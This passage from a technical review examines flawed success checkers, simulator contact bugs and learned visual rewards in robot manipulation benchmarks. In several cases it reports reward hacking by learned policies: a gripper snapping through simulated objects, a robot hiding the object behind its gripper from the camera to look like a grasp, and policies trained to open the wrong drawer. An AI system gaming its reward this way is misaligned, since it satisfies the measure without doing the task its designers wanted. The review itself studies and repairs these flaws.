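| Loose geometry | 10 | 0 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it. |
| Transient success | 3 | 0 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling. |

RoboTwin's reliance on the gripper command causes both false successes and false failures. It treats a commanded opening above 0.8 as a release and one below 0.2 as a grasp. Because the command changes before the fingers move, an object can count as released while the robot is still holding it. In another task, the robot leaves a cup on its coaster and withdraws, but RoboTwin records a failure because the last command was 0.7. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) had noted in passing that RoboTwin reads the command in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, which is mainly about placed objects that the physics engine throws back out of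 their containers.

RoboCasa365 has 17 phantom successes and one silent failure. Many of its tasks share helper functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. RoboDojo has three phantom successes and nine silent failures, mostly because its checkers require a particular orientation for objects that look the same after half a turn. RoboTwin has 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. Simulated success rates are therefore too high for RoboCasa365, as is commonly suspected, but the suspicion is only partly right for RoboTwin and wrong for RoboDojo.

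In ten of RoboTwin's phantom successes, the checker reported success while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues let the simulation continue, the object ended up in the right place all ten times. A robot that was about to let go has arguably done the task, and the checker was only early. But the checker would also report success for a robot that stopped there and kept holding the object, and the recorded episodes do not show whether the robot would have let go.

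### Three repairs

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers, first by replacing the gripper command with contact force. The gripper now counts as holding an object while its parts exert force on it, and as having released it when they do not. The mouse held above the stand now fails the check because the fingers are still pressing on it.

They also changed the success conditions to match the instruction, adding missing requirements and removing extra ones. For example, a bottle now has to be shaken if the instruction is to shake it, and two bottles no longer have to be in a particular place after being picked up.

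Finally, the conditions must hold for one second. In one case the benchmark recorded a success for a stack of three blocks that began to fall within 60 milliseconds. An object in free fall drops 4.9 metres in a second, so it cannot pass by falling through the right spot. The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 expert episodes, which suggests that the new rules did not make the tasks much harder than intended.

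Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeaver*, made a similar repair to SIMPLER-WidowX, a benchmark for a small robot arm. Like the stacking rule of Popov and colleagues, the benchmark's original rule counted an episode as a success even if the robot put the object in place but never let go. Zhu and colleagues required the object to be in place and released at the same step. Their policy averaged 77.1% under this stricter rule. They do not report its score under the original rule, so the effect of the change is unknown.

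Stricter timing rules can introduce new, unnoticed errors by rejecting tasks that were completed slowly. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) tested policies on a simulated task in which one robot arm hands a cube to another. The stricter rule required the receiving gripper to hold the cube alone for half a second within two seconds of the benchmark reporting success. One policy had 183 reported successes that failed this rule, but in 120 of them the receiving gripper still had the cube ten seconds later, so about two-thirds of the rejected handovers were slow but complete. Song and colleagues set no such deadline after the first success, although a robot that finishes in the last second of an episode would presumably fail.

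Matching a checker to its instruction also assumes that the instruction describes what the task's designers wanted. For RoboTwin's "handover block" task, Chen and colleagues found an instruction that only tells the robot to grab a red block with its left arm. In the demonstrations, the left arm passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad, and the checker requires the block to be there. Chen and colleagues relaxed the checker, and π0.5's success rate rose from 18% to 29%. For "blocks ranking size", they kept the checker and added what was missing from the instruction. Relaxing the checker is fair to a policy that receives only the instruction, but the designers of a task called "handover block" almost certainly wanted a handover.

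### What the repairs changed for released policies

Song and colleagues measured how often policies benefit from these errors by running released policies and scoring each episode with both the original and the repaired checker. They let the robot continue after the original checker reported success, so a policy about to let go of an object still had time to do it.

| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Policies | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Largest share of verdicts reversed |
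|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | 5 | −2.7 to −3.9 | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with a known defect | 6 | 0 to −3.8 | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 11 with a known defect | 6 | +0.9 to +9.1 | 9.1% |

The repairs did not change the order of the policies on any benchmark, but on RoboDojo they reduced the leader's margin to one episode out of 110 (11 tasks with ten layouts each). The leader, Rex-M1, rose from 35.5% to 40.0%, while a policy called VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. VPP's gain is the 9.1% figure, and it amounts to ten episodes. The figures for RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo come only from tasks with known defects, so the average effect over each full benchmark is probably smaller.

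Errors on single tasks can be much larger than the averages. In "click bell", the robot has to press a bell with its gripper. The simulator can report a contact point when there is still an air gap of up to 2 centimetres, and the original checker accepts this as a press. Under the repaired checker, none of π0.5's successes count, because its gripper stops above the bell. X-VLA's success rate falls from 95% to 20%, while all of LingBot-VA's successes still count. In "move stapler pad", the original checker instead rejects episodes that should pass. It gives Evo-1 no successes, but the repaired checker accepts most of its episodes, in which the stapler is on the pad but turned by a few degrees.

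The number of defects is a poor guide to how often policies run into them. Across the five RoboTwin policies, the repairs reversed 205 verdicts. Of these, 92 were for pressing without touching and 50 were for successes that did not last, although the audit had listed only one defect of the latter kind in RoboTwin. Checks that relied on the gripper command made up 15 of RoboTwin's 31 defects but produced only 15 of the 175 phantom successes among the reversals. Most policies that command the gripper to open probably then release the object.

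### Bottles, shoes and a model that cannot read

Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem while studying methods that speed up π0.5 by skipping or reusing some of its calculations. Such shortcuts should make a policy slightly worse, but on some tasks the faster versions scored higher than the original. The team plotted the paths of objects against the region each checker accepts, and watched videos when something looked wrong. They found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven benchmarks.

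In RoboTwin's "put bottles dustbin", a faster version of π0.5 called DP-Cache-Slow knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it. The bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the checker counted a success. Chen and colleagues then required the gripper to have been above the bin within the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. DP-Cache-Slow's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original π0.5 stayed at 24%. In "place shoe", by contrast, the checker required the toe to point in a direction that the instruction did not specify. Removing this condition raised the success rate of the original from 65% to 74% and that of another fast version from 68% to 69%.

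The bottle is a less clear-cut phantom success than the bell. The robot was instructed to pick the bottle up, but the result would still satisfy someone who only wants it in the bin, as with the can that the robot pushed to the pot. A gripper that stops above the bell wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants it pressed.

Unlike Song and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that repairs can change which method comes first. The results are compatible because Song and colleagues averaged over many tasks, while Chen and colleagues compared versions of a single model on individual tasks, where a few episodes can reverse the order. Chen and colleagues also began with tasks whose scores looked suspicious. Some of the reversals could be due to chance. The bottle rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each comes from 100 episodes. If so, a difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 6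 points, treating the two sets of episodes as independent. The fall from 28% to 22% is stronger evidence of a fault in the checker if it comes from scoring the same recorded episodes twice, as the method allows.

A benchmark score can mislead even when the benchmark judges every attempt correctly. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could score well without the abilities that people infer from the score. They trained a small model, with about 90 million parameters, that could not read language and instead looked up each task by number. On LIBERO, a benchmark that 79 papers used in March 2026 alone, it scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four sets of tasks, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. Its successes were valid under LIBERO's rules, but they don't show whether a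 robot can follow a written instruction. The shortcut worked less well on RoboTwin 2.0, where the model reached 60.4% against a best result of 95.8%, and on RoboCasa, where it reached 18.8% against 79.2%.

### Errors that no policy was trained to exploit

Training pushed the brick, butter and pancake policies towards whatever their formulas rewarded, but most of the policies in these audits were probably never trained on a checker's results. Models such as π0.5, X-VLA, Evo-1, VPP, GR00T N1.5 and LingBot-VA normally learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Song and colleagues do not describe how each released version was trained, and they give little more than names for some newer policies, such as Rex-M1 and Awomo-0.5. A few of the policies could have been trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's results.

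The faster versions of π0.5 are easier to interpret because they received no further training. DP-Cache-Slow has the same learned parameters as the original and differs only in reusing some calculations. The added condition caused no net drop in the original's success rate with the bottles but lowered DP-Cache-Slow's by 6 points, so learning to satisfy the checker cannot explain the difference.

More likely, an imperfect imitator tends to end up near the demonstrated result. It lowers the gripper towards the bell and stops slightly too high, or tips the bottle instead of grasping it. A checker with a missing condition or a generous tolerance accepts many of these near misses. Under the proxy-outcome test, the untouched bell still counts as gaming regardless of the cause, because the measured condition holds and the robot has not pressed the bell. To find out whether training is exploiting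 a checker, a researcher would have to check whether false successes become more common during training.

A success checker can still influence a policy trained by imitation. MimicGen, one source of RoboCasa's training data, adapts human demonstrations to new scenes and keeps only the attempts that pass the success check. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) warns that a false success enters such a dataset as a positive example, so a policy can learn to copy failures that the checker passed. Researchers also use benchmark scores to choose among versions of a policy, as Jiang and colleagues did for their small model, which favours versions that happen to benefit from the checker's errors.

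### When the verdict becomes the reward

The same verdict can also be a sparse reward, as it was in SimpleVLA-RL, which reinforces the attempts that score above the average of their group of eight. Suppose that in "click bell" one attempt presses the bell, five stop just above it and two miss altogether. The two checkers would give these advantages:

| Attempt | Original checker | Repaired checker |
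|---|---|---|
| Presses the bell (1) | +0.58 | +2.65 |
| Stops just above it (5) | +0.58 | −0.38 |
| Misses (2) | −1.73 | −0.38 |

With the original checker, training reinforces the five attempts that stop short as strongly as the one that presses the bell. Once all eight attempts stop just above the bell, they earn the same reward, which gives training no basis for changing the policy. With the repaired checker, only the press has a positive advantage. A silent failure, in which the checker rejects a completed task, would probably do less harm. If the checker rejects a stapler turned by 5 degrees, the policy can learn to align it more exactly, which takes longer but still completes the task.

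Research on language models supports this distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger cause it to stall or collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to wrongly accepted outputs that are easy to learn and conflict with the real task. Stopping above a bell looks easy to learn, but the timing of a toppling stack may be harder to repeat. *Checking the Checkers* also warns that audits of fixed outputs may understate the problem. In one study it reviews, a checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The repairs reversed 3% to 6% of verdicts on RoboTwin, but that figure may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the checks would be wrong for a policy trained on their verdicts.

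Wan and colleagues expect a policy trained on such a check to learn to pass it without completing the task, but they write that researchers have so far shown this with language models rather than robot policies. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the arm that moved the table to bring a block to its target is nearly an example.

None of these studies trains a robot policy on a checker with known defects and then rescores it with a repaired one. A researcher could now run SimpleVLA-RL's training on "click bell" twice, once with the defective checker and once with the repaired one, and count how often the gripper touches the bell.

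## When the simulator's contacts are wrong

Song and colleagues repaired RoboTwin's checkers by having them read contact forces instead of gripper commands, which helps only if the simulated contacts are right. The physics engine sometimes computes these contacts incorrectly. A formula can then correctly read an object state that could not occur on a real table, such as a peg halfway through the wall of its socket.

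### How engines separate overlapping objects

A simulator moves objects in short steps, which last 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin. An object travelling at half a metre per second covers 2 millimetres in one step, so it can end up slightly inside another object before the engine responds. The engine then pushes the two apart. MuJoCo, which runs LIBERO and RoboCasa, does this gradually, while PhysX, which runs RoboTwin and RoboDojo, does it at once.

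MuJoCo treats every contact as slightly soft. Its developers argue in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, that all physical materials deform a little and that the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft by design. The correction resembles a damped spring. For an overlap of depth φ that changes at speed φ′, the engine aims for the acceleration

```
a = -b·φ′ - k·φ
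```

where b and k set the damping and the stiffness. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which documents another simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention, explains that the overlap shrinks to nothing over roughly one time constant, without overshooting. MuJoCo's default time constant is 0.02 seconds, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, or five of RoboTwin's steps.

PhysX tries to remove the whole overlap in a single step. For an overlap of 20 millimetres and a step of 4 milliseconds, this requires a separation speed of 0.020 / 0.004 = 5 metres per second. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX recommends limiting this speed in an entry headed "Overlapping objects explode".

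Zhou and colleagues compared the two engines by placing a simulated can at 300 positions in a basket, nearly all of which had a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres. They counted a can as thrown if it left at 1 metre per second or more and travelled at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
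| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant (20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

The last row suggests that the settings matter as much as the choice of engine, since MuJoCo with stiffer contacts also throws many of the cans. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes, objects begin up to 37.7 millimetres inside the floor or table, and even with soft contacts MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. They come to rest before the policy acts, so this hardly affects the scores.

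### Pegs that could pass through their sockets

A policy can exploit an overlap when causing it earns reward. In *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (2019), the policy earned reward if the gripper still held an object after lifting it. The policy learned to press the gripper down on top of the object until the simulated fingers snapped into place around it, which real rigid objects would not allow. The researchers stopped this by penalizing force on the fingertips before the grasp.

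Assembly tasks offer more opportunities to exploit contact errors, because the parts have to touch and the gaps between them are small. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated arm to put pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance. An insertion counted as successful if the base of the peg was within 3 millimetres of the bottom of the hole and reference points on the two parts were close enough together. A peg that had passed through the wall of the socket could still meet both conditions. Even an overlap of half a millimetre roughly doubles the clearance, so a simulated peg could slide in at an angle that would jam a real one.

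Their remedy was to measure the overlap and learn less from episodes that contained it. The program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds those that lie inside the material of the socket, and records how deep the deepest one is. If this depth d exceeds 1 millimetre at any time in an episode, training ignores the episode. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

```
weight = 1 - tanh(d / ε)
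```

If ε is 1 millimetre, for example, the weight is 0.90 for an overlap of 0.1 millimetres, 0.54 for 0.5 and 0.28 for 0.9. A weight below 1 is a penalty only if the return is positive, because it would make a negative return less negative. The main insertion reward is the negative logarithm of the peg's average distance from its target position. If that distance is in metres, the reward is positive when the peg is less than a metre away, so more overlap lowers the return.

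In simulation, the policy trained with both the cut-off and the weight succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much overlap a successful trial could contain. Policies trained with only one or neither succeeded in less than 40%.

This result does not clearly show that the untreated policy exploited the simulator's contact errors. Its success rate was below 40% whether every insertion counted or only those with less than 0.5 millimetres of overlap. If it had been pushing pegs through walls, the rate should have been high by the first measure and low by the second. The policy may have used overlap to collect the reward for getting closer without completing the insertion, or the faulty episodes may have been poor training data. Tang and colleagues cite exploitation as a known risk but do not describe a policy that did it.

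They then ran the trained policies on a real arm with no further training. The arm fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 trials: 46 of 60 with pegs, 37 of 40 with gears and 17 of 20 with electrical plugs. Almost all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. These policies did not depend on passing the part through the socket's wall, since a policy that did would have failed nearly every time. The real arm never ran a policy trained without the overlap weighting, so the trials do not show how much the weighting contributed.

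In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) reward the right contacts as well as penalizing wrong ones. They replay one real demonstration in the simulator, record which parts touch at each stage, and reward the policy for bringing the same parts together in the same order. Contact between other parts reduces the reward. In a task that involved fitting a 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole, they report that policies trained this way transferred to a real robot more reliably than policies trained without the constraint. However, such a reward also discourages harmless unplanned routes. If the demonstrator had grasped the can to move it beside the pot, a policy that pushed it there would have lost reward.

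### The can thrown out of its basket

In benchmarks, a wrongly simulated contact can also spoil an attempt that was going well. For their October 2026 audit, Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of an episode, flags objects that start moving for no physical reason, and replays the episode exactly. In one RoboTwin episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

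Unlike the overlaps in the 300-position test, this overlap did not exist. Across 99 such events in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket. Yet the can had moved less than 1 millimetre in that step, and in the 35 episodes the team traced, the two pieces involved had been a median of 15 millimetres apart. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap in one step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, which is enough to throw a can out of a basket.

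The error comes from a fixed threshold. PhysX builds the can and the basket out of small convex pieces and searches for the closest points of two pieces by constructing triangles. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to be useful if

```
|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³
```

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so it depends on size as well as shape. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just under the threshold of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, and the engine discards it although its shape is fine. The search then stops early with the wrong points. PhysX can go on to measure from the far side of a thin wall and report the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap.

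PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. When the team recalculated 20 false contacts with that value, all of them disappeared, and four real overlaps remained.

On the five RoboTwin tasks where LingBot-VA places objects in thin-walled containers or stacks bowls, 40 of its 44 failures contained an ejection, though the ejection did not necessarily cause all 40. When the team replayed those 40 with the same robot commands but limited the ejected object's separation speed to 1 metre per second for 0.3 seconds around the event, 21 passed. The team also ran the policy afresh with the smaller threshold. It succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, against 89 in the released version, and episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks its score hardly changed (719 of 780, against 721), so the repair did not make tasks easier in general.

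RoboTwin's scripted expert had the same problem. The benchmark left out 22 starting scenes of the can task because the expert had failed in them. Sixteen of those failures contained an ejection, and the expert succeeded in 13 of those 16 scenes with the separation limit, so the engine's error had also affected which scenes the policies faced.

### Successes with an impossible step in them

Ejections also occurred in 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes on the five tasks. Sixteen were in the can task, where a can that flies up may land back in the basket. When the team replayed the 19 episodes with the separation limit, 10 failed. The limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an ejection, so those 10 successes probably depended on how fast the engine separated the objects. The policy may still have placed the objects well, because the limit slows the separation but leaves the false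 contact in place, and even a gentle push could move a well-placed can.

The audit found another error in RoboLab, an NVIDIA benchmark that also uses PhysX. Objects there sometimes stick to an open gripper. The team flagged an episode if, half a second after the gripper opened, the object touched only the fingers and then moved at least 10 centimetres with them within two seconds. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 that the team checked by eye, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it, and the other 10 were normal. Only five of the 179 episodes passed RoboLab's own success checks, so sticking seldom helped.

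This contact error could help a policy under a simpler reward formula. In one episode, a plate rose 10 centimetres while touching only one finger of a fully open gripper. The bonus in SAPIEN's cube-lifting tutorial depends only on height, so it would have rewarded that lift. Zhou and colleagues have not fixed the error.

### Achieved in the simulation or on a table

In these cases, the result of the proxy-outcome test depends on whether the designer intended the outcome to happen in simulation or in the real world. For example, a designer may want the simulated can in the simulated basket, or behaviour that would put a real can in a real basket. The peg in this table is hypothetical, and the other cases come from the two studies above.

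| Event in the simulator | Formula's result | Achieved in the simulation? | Achievable on a real table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper presses on an object and snaps around it | Success | Yes | No |
| A peg reaches the bottom of the hole through the socket's wall | Success | Yes | No |
| The engine throws out a can that the robot had put in the basket | Failure | No | Probably |
| A thrown can lands back in the basket | Success | Yes | Depends on how the robot had placed it |
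| A plate rises while stuck to an open gripper | Success, if the formula reads only height | Yes | No |

If the outcome only has to occur in the simulation, none of these events is gaming, and the thrown can is an ordinary failure. If it has to be achievable on a real table, the snapping gripper, the peg and the plate all count as gaming, and the thrown can becomes a silent failure. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains robot hands in simulation, uses the second standard. It uses "reward hacking" for policies that exploit unrealistic simulated physics, typically friction, and then fail on a real robot. The first standard may be enough for only comparing learning algorithms, but training in simulation to run a real robot requires the second.

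Simulation alone cannot show that a behaviour would work on a real robot, because the simulator may be wrong about the contact in question. A more accurate engine gives better evidence, but only a successful physical trial can confirm that the behaviour works, as when Tang and colleagues' arm inserted 46 pegs into real holes. A failed trial is harder to interpret, since a part can slip or a camera can misjudge a position even when the simulated contacts were accurate.

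Zhou and colleagues checked their repair with real trials. They ran five models in both versions of the engine, then trained each model further on 100 real demonstrations per task and tested it on a two-armed robot. The real tasks were stacking bowls, stacking blocks and putting objects in a basket, with ten trials each.

| Model | RoboTwin as released (of 100) | With the smaller threshold (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
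|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

HyVLA ranked first in the released benchmark but fourth on the real robot. With the smaller threshold, the simulated order matches the real one except for a tie at the top, and the rank correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.97. The closeness of that match is partly luck. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes with the smaller threshold, which brings its overall rate to 96.7% and would move it ahead of LingBot-VLA. The correlation would then be about 0.87, still far above the original 0.40.

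On RoboDojo, by contrast, correcting for ejections did not bring simulated results closer to real ones. The rank correlation between simulated and real success across eight models was 0.81 both before and after the correction. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated episodes but 3.3% of real trials, and the correction raised its simulated score to 16.7%, slightly widening the gap.

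## The same tasks when the reward is judged from camera images

In the cases so far, a formula computed the reward from positions, angles or contacts. A designer can instead have people or a trained model judge the robot from camera images. This removes the need to choose a reference point on a brick, but images can also mislead the judge.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which a simulated robot had to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a program fitted a reward function to their choices, and the policy trained on that reward. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping the object when it was not. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

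Krakovna and colleagues credit the grasping example to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but the first-hand account is in OpenAI's post. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, people compared clips of one to two seconds, while the learned reward was a small network whose inputs were numbers from the simulator instead of pixels. If the grasping experiment used the same design, the reward went wrong even though it could use the gripper's true position, because it was learned from the judgments of people who could not see depth.

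### Scores that rise without success

A learned visual reward is a model trained to score how well a robot carries out an instruction, based on camera images. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings covering 21 types of robot. For each video frame, the model estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is complete. Some training examples paired a video with the instruction for a different task and labeled the progress as zero, so that a robot would get no reward for doing the wrong task well.

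Liang and colleagues had seen an earlier model, from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), often give its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Training on those scores reinforced the mistake. On one real task, training with RoboReward raised the success rate from 20% to 55%, while Robometer raised it to 85%.

Sometimes the reward rises while the robot keeps failing. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a general vision-language model judged a simulated robot that was learning to assemble a nut. The model often classed the task as complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. In *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues,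 2026), a simulated robot failed to learn to close a microwave door when its reward came from the progress model in *Robo-Dopamine*. The true success rate was 0.5% among the fifth of checkpoints with the highest predicted reward.

A researcher can detect this failure by comparing the predicted reward with the simulator's success rate. The comparison is less useful when both rise.

### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

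In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a case with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer ended more than 20 millimetres further open than it began. The simulator supplied both measurements, but the visual reward model never received them.

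The robot used a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of actions by refining random noise in steps. After the policy had learned from demonstrations, Luo and colleagues trained it further in ten runs. Five runs used Robometer's final success probability as the reward. The other five used a state-based reward, which was the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. The runs were otherwise the same, with 5,040 training episodes each.

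| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the drawer's position | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. RoboReward had the same fault, with success up 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures up 11.6. With the state-based reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error of 3.6.

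For the real trials, the team built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, 120 times for each row of the table. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than the state-trained policies, by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Each of the three Robometer policies did so 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for each of the three state-trained policies.

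The team repeated the simulated experiment from a different starting policy and compared each test episode before and after Robometer training. Of the episodes that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-drawer failures therefore came from episodes that had achieved little before training.

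### A worked example with three outcomes

In most of the initial policy's failures, the robot makes little progress, and Robometer gives them low scores. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores nearly as high as success. Luo and colleagues explain the effect of these scores with a known result about training that raises reward but penalizes departures from the initial policy. For the best policy under such training,

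```
new share of an outcome  ∝  old share × average of exp(score / β)
```

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets training change the policy more.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every episode receives the mean score for its outcome, and let β be 0.5. The shares and scores below come from the initial policy's 512 test episodes. The score for other failures follows from the overall mean of 0.32.

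| Outcome | Old share | Mean score | exp(score / 0.5) | Old share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.618 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.476 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.4% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each one by this sum gives the new shares. An outcome's share grows if its factor is above 2.08, so success and wrong-drawer failures both become more frequent. Robometer scores success slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but those failures still grow because they mainly replace episodes that score 0.18. When training changes the policy only a little, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean score is higher than the mean of the episodes it is compared with.

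In this example, success rises by 12.5 points and wrong-drawer failures by 8.8. Luo and colleagues calculated the changes more carefully, using each episode's own score and choosing β to match the observed rise in reward. They predicted increases of 9.7 and 7.2 points, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 measured over eight training runs. The formula only changes how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training can also produce new ones, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

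If training is stronger, with β at 0.05, the same scores give 69% success and 31% wrong-drawer failures, and a still smaller β would remove those failures. But actual scores vary within each outcome, and strong training favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to start it from. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

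### Why the accuracy figure looked good

A common measure of a reward model is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer on the initial policy's episodes, this was 0.850. Against ordinary failures alone it was 0.914, and against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Since 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer,

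```
0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850
```

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Lee and colleagues had found that reward models with smaller average errors on held-out episodes led to better policies on three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that testing reward models this way is an effective guide to how well training will go. The drawer results don't contradict this, because the success rate rose. But opening the wrong drawer and never touching the cabinet both count simply as failures, so neither the average error nor the success rate shows which failures are becoming more common.

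Luo and colleagues also rescored the same images with other instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer therefore distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but does not reliably distinguish one drawer from another. The mismatched instructions in its training data came from randomly paired tasks, which probably rarely differed only in the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

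### Three placements of two cubes

They then used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy was the alternative to stacking the target, and they compared those two outcomes. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used.

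| Placement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, right stack | Predicted increase in wrong stacks? | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. A state-based reward for stacking the target removed the wrong stacks in every placement. Robometer also raised success to 88% in the second placement, largely because the target was in the position that Robometer scored higher. When the two cubes were swapped, training with Robometer taught the robot to stack the wrong one.

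The second placement also shows that the rule can be hard to apply. Wrong stacks scored 0.52 there, well above the mean of 0.34 for all episodes, so the comparison used for the drawers would have given a false warning. A researcher has to know which outcomes the policy can swap for one another, which Luo and colleagues knew from testing the initial policy with the cubes in both arrangements.

They recommend making this comparison before any training. It takes 120 to 512 episodes of the initial policy, which a person can label from video if no simulator state is available. It predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions in advance. But the studies cover only two tasks and most use Robometer, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests.

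### Putting the other objects back

The rule also suggests a fix, which is to remove the score the robot gets for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated episode, a program takes the stored state for each of the eight images that Robometer receives, returns the unnamed objects to their starting positions, and renders the images again. If the robot has pulled out the upper drawer and the instruction doesn't name it, the images given to Robometer show that drawer in its starting position.

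Moving the objects back and re-rendering the images lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training on the re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, again within the margin of error. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the cube placement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

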